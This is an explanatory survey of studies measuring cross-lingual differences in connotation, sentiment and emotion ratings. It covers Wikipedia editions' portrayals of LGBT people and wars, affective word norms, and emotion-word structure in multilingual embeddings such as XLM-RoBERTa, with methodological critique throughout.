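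Researchers have used connotation frames to measure how Wikipedia's language editions differ in describing the same people. These frames record what a verb implies about the people involved. Power is whether the subject is stronger or weaker than the object. Agency is how active and in control the subject is, and sentiment is how the writer seems to feel about the subject and the object. In "The firefighter rescued the boy", the firefighter has more power than the boy, high agency and the writer's approval. Contextual affective analysis scores each verb in the context of its sentence, then averages the scores for each person.

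Before this study, annotated lists of such connotations existed only for English. Park and colleagues took the 300 most frequent transitive verbs from English, Spanish and Russian news, with three typical contexts for each, and had three native-language annotators judge every case, producing 32,400 judgements. Agreement was low, between 0.22 and 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But most disagreements were over whether a verb was neutral, and annotators rarely gave opposite answers.

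### Why English lists do not transfer

The easier alternative is to translate an English list, but this can fail. For example, English *ask* covers both Russian *спросить* (to ask a question) and *просить* (to ask for something). A reporter who asks a minister a question has more power than a prisoner who asks for water, but a translated list would give both Russian verbs the same score.

To measure the problem, Park and colleagues compared English labels with native ones for 125 Russian and 135 Spanish verbs, after native speakers had removed doubtful translations. The labels often differed:

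| Quality | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 37.6% | 51.1% |
| Agency | 51.2% | 47.8% |
| Sentiment towards the subject | 21.6% | 34.8% |
| Sentiment towards the object | 30.4% | 37.0% |

These figures probably overstate the effect of language. The annotators in each language saw different sentences, and a verb's connotations depend on its context. For example, a boy can deserve a reward or a punishment. Annotators disagreed often enough that a second group of Americans would also have differed from the first. The study has no English-with-English baseline like the one in Thompson and colleagues' work.

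In a second experiment, which provides firmer evidence, Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict each verb's label from its contextual embedding in XLM, a multilingual language model. They scored it out of 100 with macro F1, which averages performance across the three possible labels. A classifier trained on Spanish labels scored 43.6 on power in Spanish sentences, while one trained on English labels scored 24.5. Translating the sentences into English first raised the English classifier's score to 31.7. Noise in the Spanish test labels lowers all three scores, so it can't easily explain the gap. However, the Spanish classifier had an unfair advantage because its training labels came from the same pool of annotators as the test labels.

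### The same 1,340 people in three languages

Park and colleagues then applied their best classifiers to the biographies of 1,340 LGBT people who had articles in all three languages. They matched each person with a non-LGBT person in similar Wikipedia categories, such as Tim Cook with Steve Jobs and Lily Allen with Dua Lipa, and subtracted the match's score. Comparing the raw scores across languages would have been misleading, since Russian verbs might imply less power whoever the subject is.

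The LGBT people scored significantly higher than their matches on power, agency and sentiment in English, and significantly lower on all three in Russian. In Spanish, they also scored lower on all three, but only the difference in agency was significant. The articles covered the same people in each language, so the choice of people can't explain the contrast.

Park and colleagues note that these results fit surveys of each country's acceptance of LGBT people, in which the United States scores 7.2 and Russia 3.4. The Spanish results fit less well, since Spain scores 8.1 and Argentina 6.9, so Spanish articles should look more like the English ones than they do.

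Some of the difference comes from which facts the editors included. The Russian article on the activist Cleve Jones reported that he received threats and that two attackers tried to kill him after he announced on television that he had HIV. The English article left this out and focused on projects he had started. The classifier gave the Russian sentence negative power and agency, but a sympathetic writer could also have included the attack, so a low power score doesn't show hostility.

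### War articles in 68 languages

In an earlier study, *Is Wikipedia Really Neutral?*, Zhou, Cristea and Roberts (2015) collected 666 articles in 68 languages about 30 wars since 1945, a subject on which editors may have a side. They translated the articles into English with Google Translate and kept the sentences containing at least one of about 6,800 opinion words. A sentiment program then scored each sentence from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). Its scores were correct for 72% of the 200 sentences they had labelled by hand.

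An article's score was the sum of its sentence scores. The researchers also scored each "concept" (a named person, place or organisation) by adding up the scores of the sentences that mentioned it.

Every article had a negative score. For 80% of the wars, the official languages of the countries that fought ranked in the more negative half. The English, Chinese and Korean articles on the Korean War were the most negative, and the Japanese one was the least negative. The Polish article was the most negative of those on the war in north-west Pakistan. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Poles felt involved because extremists there had kidnapped and killed a Polish engineer.

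Adding up the sentiment scores of sentences makes long articles look extreme. Ten sentences averaging −0.5 give a total of −5, while 40 with the same average give −20. The correlation between an article's word count and the strength of its sentiment averaged 0.97, so the rankings are close to rankings by length. English ranked as the most negative language on the Algerian War and Argentina's Dirty War, in which no English-speaking country fought. Zhou and colleagues conclude that articles become more extreme as more people contribute, but they measured article length, not the number of contributors.

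The concept scores have the same weakness. In the Russian article on the civil war in Tajikistan, 51 names had a total of −2 or lower, compared with 15 in the French article. This is good evidence that Russian editors wrote about the war in more detail, but weak evidence that they felt more strongly about it.

### How editions describe their own side

Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, avoided the length problem by using averages. They studied 16,058 articles about 2,542 battles since 1900, drawn from 20 editions. After translating the articles into English, they identified the subject, verb and object of each sentence and looked up the verb in an English connotation list. They then compared the average scores of each edition's own side with those of its enemy.

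Seven editions showed a significant difference between how they described their own side and the enemy. Japanese and Hebrew articles gave their own side more power and agency, English articles gave it more agency, and Russian articles gave it more power, agency and positive sentiment. Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese articles gave their own side less power and agency. When these three editions did describe their side as strong, they tended to use verbs such as *resist* and *defend*.

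Much of this pattern may be accurate reporting, since the winners of a battle capture more towns than the losers. The share of battles a language's side won correlated at 0.95 with its lead in power over the enemy. The Japanese side won 61% of its battles and the Vietnamese side 32%.

Battle results don't fully explain the differences between languages. Xia and Gomez-Zara scored each verb as −1, 0 or 1 and ran a regression that controlled for wins, losses and editing behaviour. The lead in power was still 0.34 higher in Japanese articles than in English ones, and 0.40 lower in Vietnamese articles. Winning a battle instead of drawing it raised the lead by only 0.11.

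Wikipedia editions gave similar descriptions of battles in which neither language community fought, with similarity scores of 0.7 to 0.9 between editions. This suggests that involvement drives the differences, but the researchers did not calculate the same score for editions whose own side fought.

### Do the tools cause the differences?

The measuring tools could behave differently in each language and create differences that aren't in the articles. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (Chen, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of this problem. Chen compared the opening sections of articles on 150 concepts in 20 editions using LaBSE, a model that places sentences from many languages in one vector space. He measured the distance between two articles as 1 minus their cosine similarity.

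Thirty of the concepts were subjects such as chemical elements, numbers and animals, which editors everywhere should describe similarly. The average distance between two languages' articles on these concepts still ranged from 0.107 for Persian and Indonesian to 0.389 for Hindi and Chinese. Professionally translated copies of the same text produced a similar ranking of language pairs, so most of the variation between pairs came from the model.

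Chen subtracted each pair's baseline from its other distances. Religious concepts then differed by 0.034 more than the baseline and scientific ones by 0.024 less. *Censorship* was well above the baseline (0.108) and *democracy* well below it (−0.068). With two other models, religion was not significantly above the baseline, but it was still the most divergent subject and science the least.

Sentiment scores are unreliable too. When Xia and Gomez-Zara asked native speakers to judge sample sentences, the English list matched their judgements of power about 70–80% of the time in English, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. It matched their judgements of sentiment towards the subject only 31% of the time in English, about the same as random guessing among three answers. Translation can't explain this, because the English sentences weren't translated.

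The good results for power seem to conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that power often changes in translation. One possible reason is that the newer study's annotators saw an English translation beside the original, which may have biased their answers towards English. Verbs such as *attack* and *capture* may also vary less between languages than everyday verbs do.

The best protection against the tool's errors is to compare scores within each language first, as with the matched biographies. This cancels out errors that affect both people in a pair, or both sides in a battle, but not errors that differ between the two groups.

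Xia and Gomez-Zara also cite an earlier comparison of articles on 35 conflicts, in which trained human raters found that editions presented their own group as less immoral and less responsible than its opponent. This is compatible with the low power scores in Arabic and Vietnamese, since describing a group as a victim gives it both less power and less blame.

### From slanted text to slanted vectors

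None of these studies trained word vectors on the articles they compared, but an invented example shows how slant in a text can affect a word's vector. Suppose two editions describe the same partisans. In the first edition, *defended* appears near *partisans* 12 times and *burned* appears near it 5 times. In the second, *defended* appears near it 9 times and *burned* 12 times. In both editions, *heroes* has the vector (24, 7) and *looters* has (7, 24).

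| Measure for *partisans* | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | (12, 5) | (9, 12) |
| Cosine with *heroes* | 0.994 | 0.800 |
| Cosine with *looters* | 0.628 | 0.936 |
| Difference | 0.366 | −0.136 |

The editors' choices change the co-occurrence counts, which change the direction of the word's vector, even if every sentence in both editions is true. The nearest neighbour of *partisans* switches from *heroes* in one edition to *looters* in the other. If *heroes* is the pleasant attribute word and *looters* the unpleasant one, the WEAT score of *partisans* changes from positive to negative.

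A slanted sentence may not affect the vector for the name of the person or event it describes. None of the three sentences about Turing's injections contains his name. The English subject is *he*, the Spanish sentence omits the subject, and the Russian one calls him *the scientist*. Skip-gram would adjust the vectors for those words and for *injections*, but not for *Turing*. A model with contextual embeddings processes more text at once and can connect the pronoun with the name.

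A word's embedding also depends on how much text contains the word. A common word such as *scientist* appears in thousands of articles, so a slant has to recur across many of them to move it noticeably. The embedding of a small battle's name, like that of a dissident's name in Baidu Baike, depends on very few articles. Article length, which distorted the scores of Zhou and colleagues, has a real effect on embeddings. If most of an edition's text about Algeria concerns the war, *Algeria* will lie near words for violence, however neutral each sentence is.

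Differences in agency may not show up as differences in valence. *Accepted* and *chose* are both fairly pleasant words, so a test that uses only pleasant and unpleasant words could miss the contrast.

Some text also comes from other language editions. Chen found that bots or Wikipedia's translation tool had probably shaped 44 of the 106 Swahili articles he checked. Translated articles can keep the original edition's framing, so vectors trained on them may not reflect how Swahili speakers would have described the subject.

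The date of the corpus matters too. *Converging "Truths"?* (2025), a working paper, follows articles on more than 100 old battles through two decades of edits and reports that the language editions grew more alike, especially after Wikipedia added standard fact boxes and links between editions. In 2007 the French and German articles on the Battle of Aspern-Essling (1809) differed by 9,000 on the number of French casualties, but the gap later shrank to 500. Vectors trained on an old copy of Wikipedia may therefore contain differences that editors have since removed, and a fair comparison of two editions needs copies from the same date.

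## Human emotion ratings and embeddings in Polish, English and French

Differences between Wikipedia editions over a battle or a biography are weak evidence of how speakers feel about ordinary words. If Polish and English speakers disagreed about whether *holiday* and *debt* are pleasant, their embeddings should differ too. If they agree, a large difference between the embeddings probably comes from the text or the method. Affective norms, which are people's emotional ratings of words, show how far speakers agree, and two studies have used them to check how far embeddings in different languages share a positive-negative axis.

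### Ratings of 100,000 words in ten languages

For *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014), Dodds, Clark and colleagues paid native speakers to rate about 10,000 common words in each of ten languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Indonesian, Korean and Russian. Fifty people rated each word from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 5 as neutral. The words were the most frequent in 24 collections of text, such as books, tweets, subtitles and song lyrics. In all 24 collections, the median word scored above 5.

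The comparison between languages used only words that came back unchanged when Google Translate translated them into the other language and back. Across the 45 pairs of languages, the ratings of these words correlated at 0.73 to 0.89, so one language's ratings account for 53% to 79% of the variation in another's.

The true agreement could be lower, because back-translation tends to remove words with no close equivalent, and speakers may well disagree most about those. It could also be higher, because some bad translations survive. English raters took *lying* to mean telling lies, but its Spanish translation, *acostado*, means lying down.

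The average positivity of a language's words also depends on the source they are taken from. Russian words from books had a lower median positivity than Russian words from Twitter, while in German and English the words from books had the higher median. *Ousiometrics* (Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of English, attributes the positive lean to a more basic preference for words about safe things over words about dangerous ones.

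If pleasant words are used more often than unpleasant ones, the imbalance can create an apparent preference in an embedding association test. Dodds and colleagues found almost no link between happiness and frequency, with happiness falling by only about 0.1 points per 10,000 places down the frequency ranking. But *Positive words carry less information than negative words* (2011) examined word lists in three languages, each balanced between positive and negative words, and found that the positive ones appeared more often on the web. In *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013) found that valence rose by about two points from the rarest words to the most frequent. They suggest that an earlier study by Dodds's group missed the link because it covered a narrower range of frequencies.

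### People agree less about arousal, even in one language

Dodds's raters scored only happiness. Warriner and colleagues collected ratings for valence, arousal and dominance, then compared them with earlier ratings in English and other languages. The table lists the correlations.

| New English ratings compared with | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older English ratings | 0.953 | 0.759 | 0.795 |
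| Spanish ratings | 0.924 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Portuguese ratings | 0.924 | 0.635 | 0.774 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.847 | 0.575 | – |

Valence has the highest correlation in every row and arousal the lowest. The arousal correlation is only 0.759 even in the first row, where both sets of ratings are in the same language, so most of the shortfall in the Spanish row has little to do with the change of language. People agree less about how exciting a word is than about how pleasant it is. For dominance, the new English ratings correlate more strongly with the Spanish ratings than with the older English ones.

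The Dutch row is harder to compare with the others because it covers 3,701 words, while the other three cover nearly the same set of about 1,000 words.

### Checking embeddings against the ratings

Toney and Caliskan (2021), in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, tested whether embeddings contain these valence ratings. They used fastText vectors in seven languages and a version of WEAT that scores one word at a time:

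$$\mathrm{score}(w) = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \mathrm{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)}{\mathrm{sd}_{x \in A \cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

As before, A is the list of pleasant words and B the list of unpleasant ones. Suppose *holiday* has cosines of 0.5 and 0.4 with two pleasant words, and 0.2 and 0.1 with two unpleasant ones. The averages differ by 0.3 and the standard deviation of the four cosines is about 0.16, so *holiday* scores about 1.9.

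Toney and Caliskan scored up to 381 words per language and correlated the scores with ratings by speakers of that language. They also correlated the speakers' ratings across languages.

| Language | Embedding scores with the language's own ratings | The language's ratings with English ratings |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.87 | – |
| Chinese | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Portuguese | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Spanish | 0.83 | 0.95 |
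| German | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Polish | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Turkish | 0.73 | 0.87 |

In every language, the embeddings captured a good deal about which words are pleasant. But Polish ratings are closer to English ratings (0.94) than to the scores from Polish embeddings (0.79). So if the embeddings of a Polish word and its English translation differ in valence, the cause is more likely to be an error in one of the embeddings than a difference between the speakers. Showing a real difference between speakers would require ratings or other evidence from people.

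The correlations between languages are higher here than in Dodds's study, probably because the word lists differ. Toney and Caliskan used a list that psychologists had compiled for research on pleasantness, and experts had translated most of the rating sets. Dodds's lists came from word counts and contain many emotionally neutral words, for which small disagreements affect a correlation more.

Turkish comes last in both columns. On average, its ratings were also the least similar to those of the other languages, though Chinese ratings were nearly as distant. Turkish may have poorer vectors, noisier ratings, or speakers whose feelings are more distinctive, but the correlations alone aren't enough to tell which.

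Among 143 words rated in all seven languages, *terrific*, *loyal*, *humor*, *hatred* and *depression* varied least. *Execution*, *party*, *vomit*, *malaria* and *torture* varied most, though the variation was small for every word. *Party* can mean a celebration or a political organization, and *execution* can mean a killing or the carrying out of a plan. Nobody is likely to find vomit, malaria or torture pleasant, so the disagreement there must be about how unpleasant they are.

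### Stable and variable associations

Toney and Caliskan also ran three ordinary WEATs in the seven languages. The variance of the effect sizes across languages was 0.13 for flowers against insects, 0.09 for instruments against weapons, and 0.45 for the stereotype that links science with men and arts with women. They conclude that valence is widely shared while social stereotypes depend on culture.

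Grammatical gender accounts for some of the variation in the stereotype. The Polish result went against the usual stereotype because most of the Polish science words are grammatically feminine. When Toney and Caliskan removed grammatical gender from the vectors, the usual stereotype appeared.

Some of the variation in the other two tests may come from mistranslation. The published Chinese list translates the weapon *club* as a social club (*俱乐部*) and *tank* as a jar or can (*罐*). The Chinese and Polish lists both translate the insect *fly* as the verb *to fly*. Errors like these make the weapon and insect lists less unpleasant, so the languages may agree even more than the variances indicate.

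Valence in English embeddings also stayed close to human ratings when the training text changed. Seven sets of embeddings, made with different algorithms from different sources, correlated with the ratings at 0.82 to 0.88. Embeddings trained on text from each decade between 1800 and 1990 correlated with ratings published in 1986 at 0.75 to 0.82.

### Finding a direction for an emotion

ValNorm shows that each language's embeddings match its speakers' ratings, but it doesn't compare embeddings across languages. Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) compared Polish, English and French embeddings in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*. They looked for a direction in each embedding space along which valence, arousal or dominance increases, and measured the angle between the languages' directions. Their method extends one designed in *Measuring Individual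 Differences in Meaning* to relate people's descriptions of a concept to a number, such as a questionnaire score.

The Polish ratings cover 4,905 words, the English ones 13,915 and the French ones 1,031. The French set has no dominance ratings. For the vectors, Sikora and colleagues used ready-made embeddings by Conneau and colleagues, which come from Wikipedia text and which an orthogonal mapping had placed in one shared space. The program finds the direction from the rated words alone, using partial least squares, a technique that looks for directions along which vectors and ratings change together. In its simplest form, which the study used to compare languages, the direction *g* is

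$$\beta_j = \frac{1}{s_j}\sum_i Z_{ij}\,y_i, \qquad g = \frac{\beta}{|\beta|}$$

Here Zᵢⱼ is the number at position *j* in the vector of word *i*, after subtracting that position's average and dividing by its standard deviation, sⱼ, and yᵢ is the rating of word *i*, standardized in the same way. Each βⱼ is large and positive if highly rated words tend to have high numbers at position *j*. Dividing by the length of β makes *g* a vector of length 1.

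In this example, two languages have four words each. The mapping has matched the translations perfectly, so each pair shares one vector. The invented ratings show how far above or below average each word is.

| Word | Vector | Rating in language A | Rating in language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *wedding* | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| *picnic* | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| *storm* | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| *prison* | (−1, −1) | −3 | −3 |

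Speakers of B live in a dry country, where a storm is welcome. Both positions have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so we find β by multiplying each word's vector by its rating and adding the results. This gives (8, 4) for A and (4, 8) for B. Standardizing the ratings would change only the lengths of these vectors. The cosine between the two directions is 64/80, or 0.8, so the valence axes of the two languages are mostly aligned, though their speakers rate picnics and storms differently.

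### Two permutation tests and a bootstrap

To interpret a cosine of 0.8, Sikora and colleagues ran two permutation tests. The first tests whether the directions are more alike than expected by chance. They shuffled the ratings among the words within each language, which destroys any link between vectors and emotion ratings, and then fitted both directions again. They repeated this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of cosines from the shuffled data that are at least as high as the real one, with one added to the numerator and denominator so that it can't be zero.

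The second test checks whether the two languages' directions differ. It pools the rated words from both languages and randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes. Because each group is a random mixture of both languages, the two groups' directions should be nearly identical, with a cosine close to 1. If the cosine between the two languages' directions is far below the cosines from the random splits, that is evidence of a difference.

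Both tests can give significant results at once, as they would if two directions were similar but not identical. The toy languages are an example.

Sikora and colleagues used a bootstrap to measure how precise the cosine is. A program draws words at random from each list, allowing repeats, until it has a new list of the same length. It then finds the directions again and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting cosines gives a 95% interval around the cosine from the original lists.

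### How closely the directions match

The first test was significant (p < 0.001) for every pair of languages and every dimension, but this only rules out the possibility that the languages have nothing in common. The intervals for the cosines are more informative.

| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| English and French | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.73 | – |
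| Polish and French | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.74 | – |

The English and Polish directions are about 28 degrees apart for valence, 36 for arousal and 47 for dominance. Sikora and colleagues conclude that the two languages mostly share valence and differ more in arousal and dominance.

The French results only weakly support the idea that valence is more widely shared than arousal. When French is compared with English, the intervals for valence and arousal overlap, and when it is compared with Polish, they are almost the same. The ratings themselves are better evidence, because valence had the highest agreement in every comparison that Warriner and colleagues made. Even when the cosine is high for the vocabulary as a whole, single words, such as those for pride and shame, can differ greatly.

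The French cosines may be low because only 993 French words had vectors, compared with 3,584 Polish and 13,541 English words. A direction based on fewer words contains more random error, which nearly always turns it away from the other language's direction. The bootstrap doesn't correct for this, because it centres the interval on the observed cosine, which the error has already lowered. One could test this explanation by drawing 993 English words at random, finding their direction and comparing it with the Polish one. If the cosine for valence fell from 0.88 to about 0.7, the small number of French words would be enough to explain the French results.

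Polish and English ratings agree least on dominance. Noisy ratings can't explain this, because both the English and the Polish raters were more consistent about dominance than about arousal. English ratings also agree with Spanish and Portuguese ones more on dominance than on arousal. The low figure for dominance comes from a single pair of languages, so it may reflect something specific to the Polish and English ratings.

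### Words that lie along the difference

To see what the disagreement is about, Sikora and colleagues subtracted one direction from the other. In the toy case, A's direction minus B's points exactly at *picnic* and directly away from *storm*, while *wedding* and *prison* lie at right angles to it. With real vectors, they took the 100 words closest to each end of the difference in each vocabulary and sorted them into clusters of similar words. These are some of the words for English and Polish, with the Polish ones in translation:

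| Dimension | Polish end | English end |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | *killed*, *fatally*, *tuberculosis*, *heart attack*, *hospitalization* | *colorful*, *vibrant*, *artistic*, *sightseeing*, *kayaking* |
| Dominance | *ruler*, *monarch*, *terrorist*, *warlord*, *demon* | *kitchen*, *toilet*, *breakfast*, *tidying*, *apologies* |

They suggest that arousal has more to do with physical danger in Polish and with leisure and beauty in English. They also suggest that Polish speakers associate dominance with rulers and violence, while English speakers associate it with control over daily life. They call these ideas exploratory. *Kayaking* is at the English end because the English direction ranks it higher for arousal than the Polish direction does. This doesn't mean that English speakers find kayaking more exciting than murder.

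A simpler explanation for the arousal clusters may be that arousal is more closely tied to unpleasantness in the Polish ratings than in the English ones. *Affective Norms for 4900 Polish Words Reload (ANPW_R)* (Imbir, 2016) reports a correlation of −0.464 between valence and arousal, compared with −0.185 in the English ratings. The Polish arousal direction therefore points more towards unpleasant words, and subtracting the English direction should leave illness and killing at one end and pleasant things at the other, which matches the clusters.

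The instructions may have contributed to this difference. The Polish raters read a description of high arousal that included rage and anger as well as euphoria. The English description left out rage and anger and used words like *stimulated*, *jittery* and *wide-awake*. Polish speakers may really find danger more arousing, but showing this would require removing the effect of valence from both sets of ratings and finding the directions again.

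The raters may also have understood dominance differently. The English instructions asked how much in control a word made the reader feel. Someone who instead judged the power of the thing itself would score *tyrant* high rather than low. Imbir thought untrained raters might find the scale difficult and so gave them an extra description. Rulers, terrorists and demons would end up at the Polish end if some Polish raters still judged the power of the thing. However, dominance correlates with valence about equally in both languages (0.69 in Polish and 0.72 in English), so this confusion can't have been much more common among the Poles.

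### Clusters that come from Wikipedia

Some clusters are unrelated to emotion. The French ends include surnames from Quebec, such as *Tremblay* and *Gagnon*, and the Polish end for valence includes adjectives formed from place names like Kraków and Opole. Sikora and colleagues recognize these clusters as products of the training text.

Sikora and colleagues seem to have missed another group of words. The English end for dominance contains *userfication*, *userfy* and *userfied*, which Wikipedia editors use for moving an article into an editor's personal space. The same cluster contains *hopefully*, *glad*, *tidying*, *apologies* and *reconsider*, which sound like editors discussing a deletion. The researchers read the administrative words as a sign that English speakers find control in bureaucratic order, but the cluster more likely reflects how Wikipedia's editors talk to each other. The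 English end for valence has a similar group of terms for disciplining editors, including *unblocked*, *indeffed* (blocked indefinitely) and *evading*.

The words for kitchens and toilets don't have this problem. They form a separate cluster, and Polish words for sleeping, breakfast and beds appear at the same end of the contrast. This part of the contrast is worth testing with new human ratings.

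### Different word lists and the effect of the mapping

The three lists contain different words, and that alone can change a language's direction. Suppose speakers of B felt exactly as speakers of A do, but their list left out *picnic*. With the remaining three words, the formula gives a direction of (5, 4) instead of (2, 1), and the cosine between the languages falls from 1 to 0.98.

The real lists differ far more. According to Concepticon's *Concept list Monnier 2014 1031*, the French list has 969 nouns, 62 adjectives and no verbs. Verbs make up 23% of the Polish list and 13% of the English one. The English list deliberately includes taboo words, which may explain the cluster of words for sexual anatomy at the English end for arousal in the comparison with French. The second permutation test can't distinguish such effects from differences in feeling, as Sikora and colleagues acknowledge,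 because it would also detect differences in the kinds of words listed.

The raters also differed. The English raters were US residents aged 16 to 87, while the Polish raters were students in Warsaw aged 18 to 32. The French ratings, in *Affective norms for french words (FAN)*, came from 469 young adults. *Corrigendum* (Imbir, 2021) reported that the published Polish file gave the wrong values for 193 words, but these are only 4% of the list, too few to explain much.

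The English and Polish lists both draw on the same older set of 1,034 English words, which the Polish list includes in translation. Researchers could compare the two languages more fairly by fitting the directions to these shared words alone. If the cosine for dominance then rose well above 0.7, the choice of words would account for much of the difference.

The mapping is harder to deal with. It pulls translations together, which may make the directions look more alike than they are, but where it fits badly, it lowers the cosine. Neither effect easily explains why English and Polish agree more on valence than on dominance, because both comparisons use the same mapping. A bad fit is also unlikely to explain the low French results, since French has a larger Wikipedia than Polish and should be at least as easy to map onto English.

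Researchers could also avoid the mapping by fitting a valence direction in each language's separate space, using it to score every word, and correlating the scores of translation pairs.

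## Emotion words in XLM-RoBERTa and the pull towards English

Another way to avoid a mapping is to compare the distances between words inside each space. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, did this for emotion words in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model widely used at the time. They concluded that its Spanish, Chinese and Japanese emotion words had moved towards their English equivalents. Association tests had already found weaker preferences in multilingual models, but hadn't shown which language was responsible.

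### Comparing distances instead of vectors

If two models represent joy in the same way, emotions close to joy in one should be close to joy in the other, whatever the orientation and scale of the two spaces. Havaldar and colleagues illustrate this with the distances from *joy* to four other emotions:

| Distance from *joy* to | English model | XLM-RoBERTa, in English | Spanish model |
|---|---|---|---|
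| *anger* | 13.05 | 28.44 | 0.39 |
| *elation* | 9.85 | 6.68 | 0.41 |
| *sadness* | 12.55 | 28.48 | 0.37 |
| *happiness* | 2.23 | 4.25 | 0.35 |

The first two columns correlate at about 0.83, so XLM-RoBERTa arranges these English emotions much as the English model does. Three of XLM-RoBERTa's four distances are about twice as large, but scale doesn't affect a correlation. The English and Spanish models correlate at about 0.60. That figure depends almost entirely on *happiness*, which is closest to *joy* in both models. Without *happiness*, the correlation would be −0.78.

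The real experiment used 271 emotions, so each emotion had 270 distances. For each one, the researchers averaged the vectors of two short phrases, such as "I feel joy" and "I am joyful", because a bare word can be ambiguous. They machine-translated the phrases into Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, and native speakers checked a sample. The similarity score for emotion *i* is

$$r_i = \rho\Big(\big(|a_i - a_j|\big)_{j \neq i},\ \big(|b_i - b_j|\big)_{j \neq i}\Big)$$

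Here aᵢ is the emotion's vector in one model or language, bᵢ is its vector in the other, the bars mean straight-line distance, and ρ is the Pearson correlation. The published figures are averages over all 271 emotions. The method resembles Thompson's semantic alignment score, but it compares each emotion with all the others on the list instead of only its nearest neighbours.

### English keeps its structure and the others change

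The researchers compared XLM-RoBERTa with four models that each covered one language. All five were versions of the same design, RoBERTa.

| Language | Its own model with XLM-RoBERTa | With English, in single-language models | With English, inside XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.758 | – | – |
| Spanish | 0.318 | 0.222 | 0.628 |
| Chinese | 0.378 | 0.213 | 0.437 |
| Japanese | 0.332 | 0.055 | 0.485 |

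The other languages' emotions are arranged very differently from the English ones in the single-language models, but much more similarly in XLM-RoBERTa. The first column suggests that the other languages moved towards English, since only English keeps most of its arrangement from the single-language model.

Individual emotions vary widely around the averages. In XLM-RoBERTa, the standard deviations across emotions are between 0.35 and 0.39, so some emotions match their English equivalents closely and others hardly at all. Havaldar and colleagues found no clear pattern in which emotions matched closely.

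The researchers compared each language only with English. If Spanish and Chinese also became more similar to each other, all the languages may have converged on a common arrangement, and "Anglocentric", their word for the result, would be too specific. They could check this with the same vectors, because the method works for any pair of languages.

### Implicit and explicit alignment

Havaldar and colleagues attribute the similarity inside XLM-RoBERTa to what they call implicit alignment, which happens when a model learns from texts on the same topics in several languages. English and Spanish encyclopedia articles about funerals both put words for grief near words for death, along with many of the same names and dates. Because one network processes both languages, it can give the English and Spanish words for grief similar vectors.

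The parallel text has been attributed to Wikipedia, whose editions cover many of the same topics. But *Lost in Activations* (Singh, De Clercq and Lefever, 2026) describes XLM-RoBERTa's training corpus as CC100, a collection of web pages in 100 languages. Matching encyclopedia articles are therefore probably not the main source, though web pages also share topics, less closely than Wikipedia editions do.

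Models may not need joint training to represent two languages similarly. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes separate networks trained on two languages whose grammars shared their upper levels. The networks still arranged translated sentences similarly, but the similarity was weaker when a language had less training data.

In explicit alignment, an English model first produces a vector for an English sentence. Developers then deliberately train a multilingual model to give that vector to both the sentence and its translation. Havaldar and colleagues use the example of "I feel frustrated" and its standard Chinese translation, *我感到沮丧*. A Chinese speaker might well say something else in a situation where an English speaker would say "I feel frustrated". But if the training works perfectly, the two sentences get identical vectors, and no program that uses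 those vectors can distinguish them.

To see how much this changes, the researchers compared XLM-RoBERTa with an explicitly aligned model. The arrangement of emotions correlated at 0.483 between the two models in English, 0.332 in Japanese, 0.280 in Spanish and only 0.102 in Chinese. A lower correlation means a larger change, and even English changed a good deal. The correlations don't show that the other languages became more like English, although the English training target makes that likely. The aligned model had also learned to match paraphrases, which may account for part of the change in every language.

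Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, provide better evidence that alignment can erase real differences, because they tested one model before and after alignment. They applied four alignment methods to Gemma 12B, an open model from Google, and asked it questions in six languages. Some questions had the same answer everywhere, such as what percentage of the body is water. Others had local answers, such as the emergency telephone number, and the model had to infer the place from the language of the question.

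All four methods improved average accuracy on the universal questions and reduced it on the local ones. One gained 1.9 percentage points on universal questions and lost 3.4 on local ones. The questions were about facts and customs, so the results don't show how much emotional meaning a model loses.

### Pride and shame in English and Japanese

A change in distances doesn't show what happened to any particular emotion. Havaldar and colleagues therefore looked at pride and shame, which psychologists have often compared in the United States and Japan. Based on that research, they predicted that English pride would be more positive and more arousing than Japanese pride, and that English shame would be more negative than Japanese shame.

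They built a valence axis by averaging the vectors of five pleasant emotions, such as *happy* and *delighted*, and five unpleasant ones, such as *miserable* and *afraid*. The axis runs from −1 at the unpleasant average to 1 at the pleasant one. They built an arousal axis the same way, from words like *sleepy* and *calm* to words like *alarmed* and *excited*. They averaged the English and Japanese versions of the end points, then placed "I am proud" and "I am ashamed" on the axes in both languages.

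As predicted, English pride was slightly more positive than Japanese pride, and English shame was slightly more negative than Japanese shame. But English pride was not more arousing. The same was true in XLM-RoBERTa and the explicitly aligned model. The researchers called the results inconclusive.

The two successful predictions are weaker evidence than they look. Both would come true if Japanese phrases lay a little closer to the middle of the valence axis, whatever the emotion. Ruling this out would require measuring how far apart ordinary pairs lie, such as "I am tired" and its Japanese translation. The predictions also drew partly on how openly people express pride, but a norm against boasting might make "I am proud" rarer in Japanese text without making pride less pleasant.

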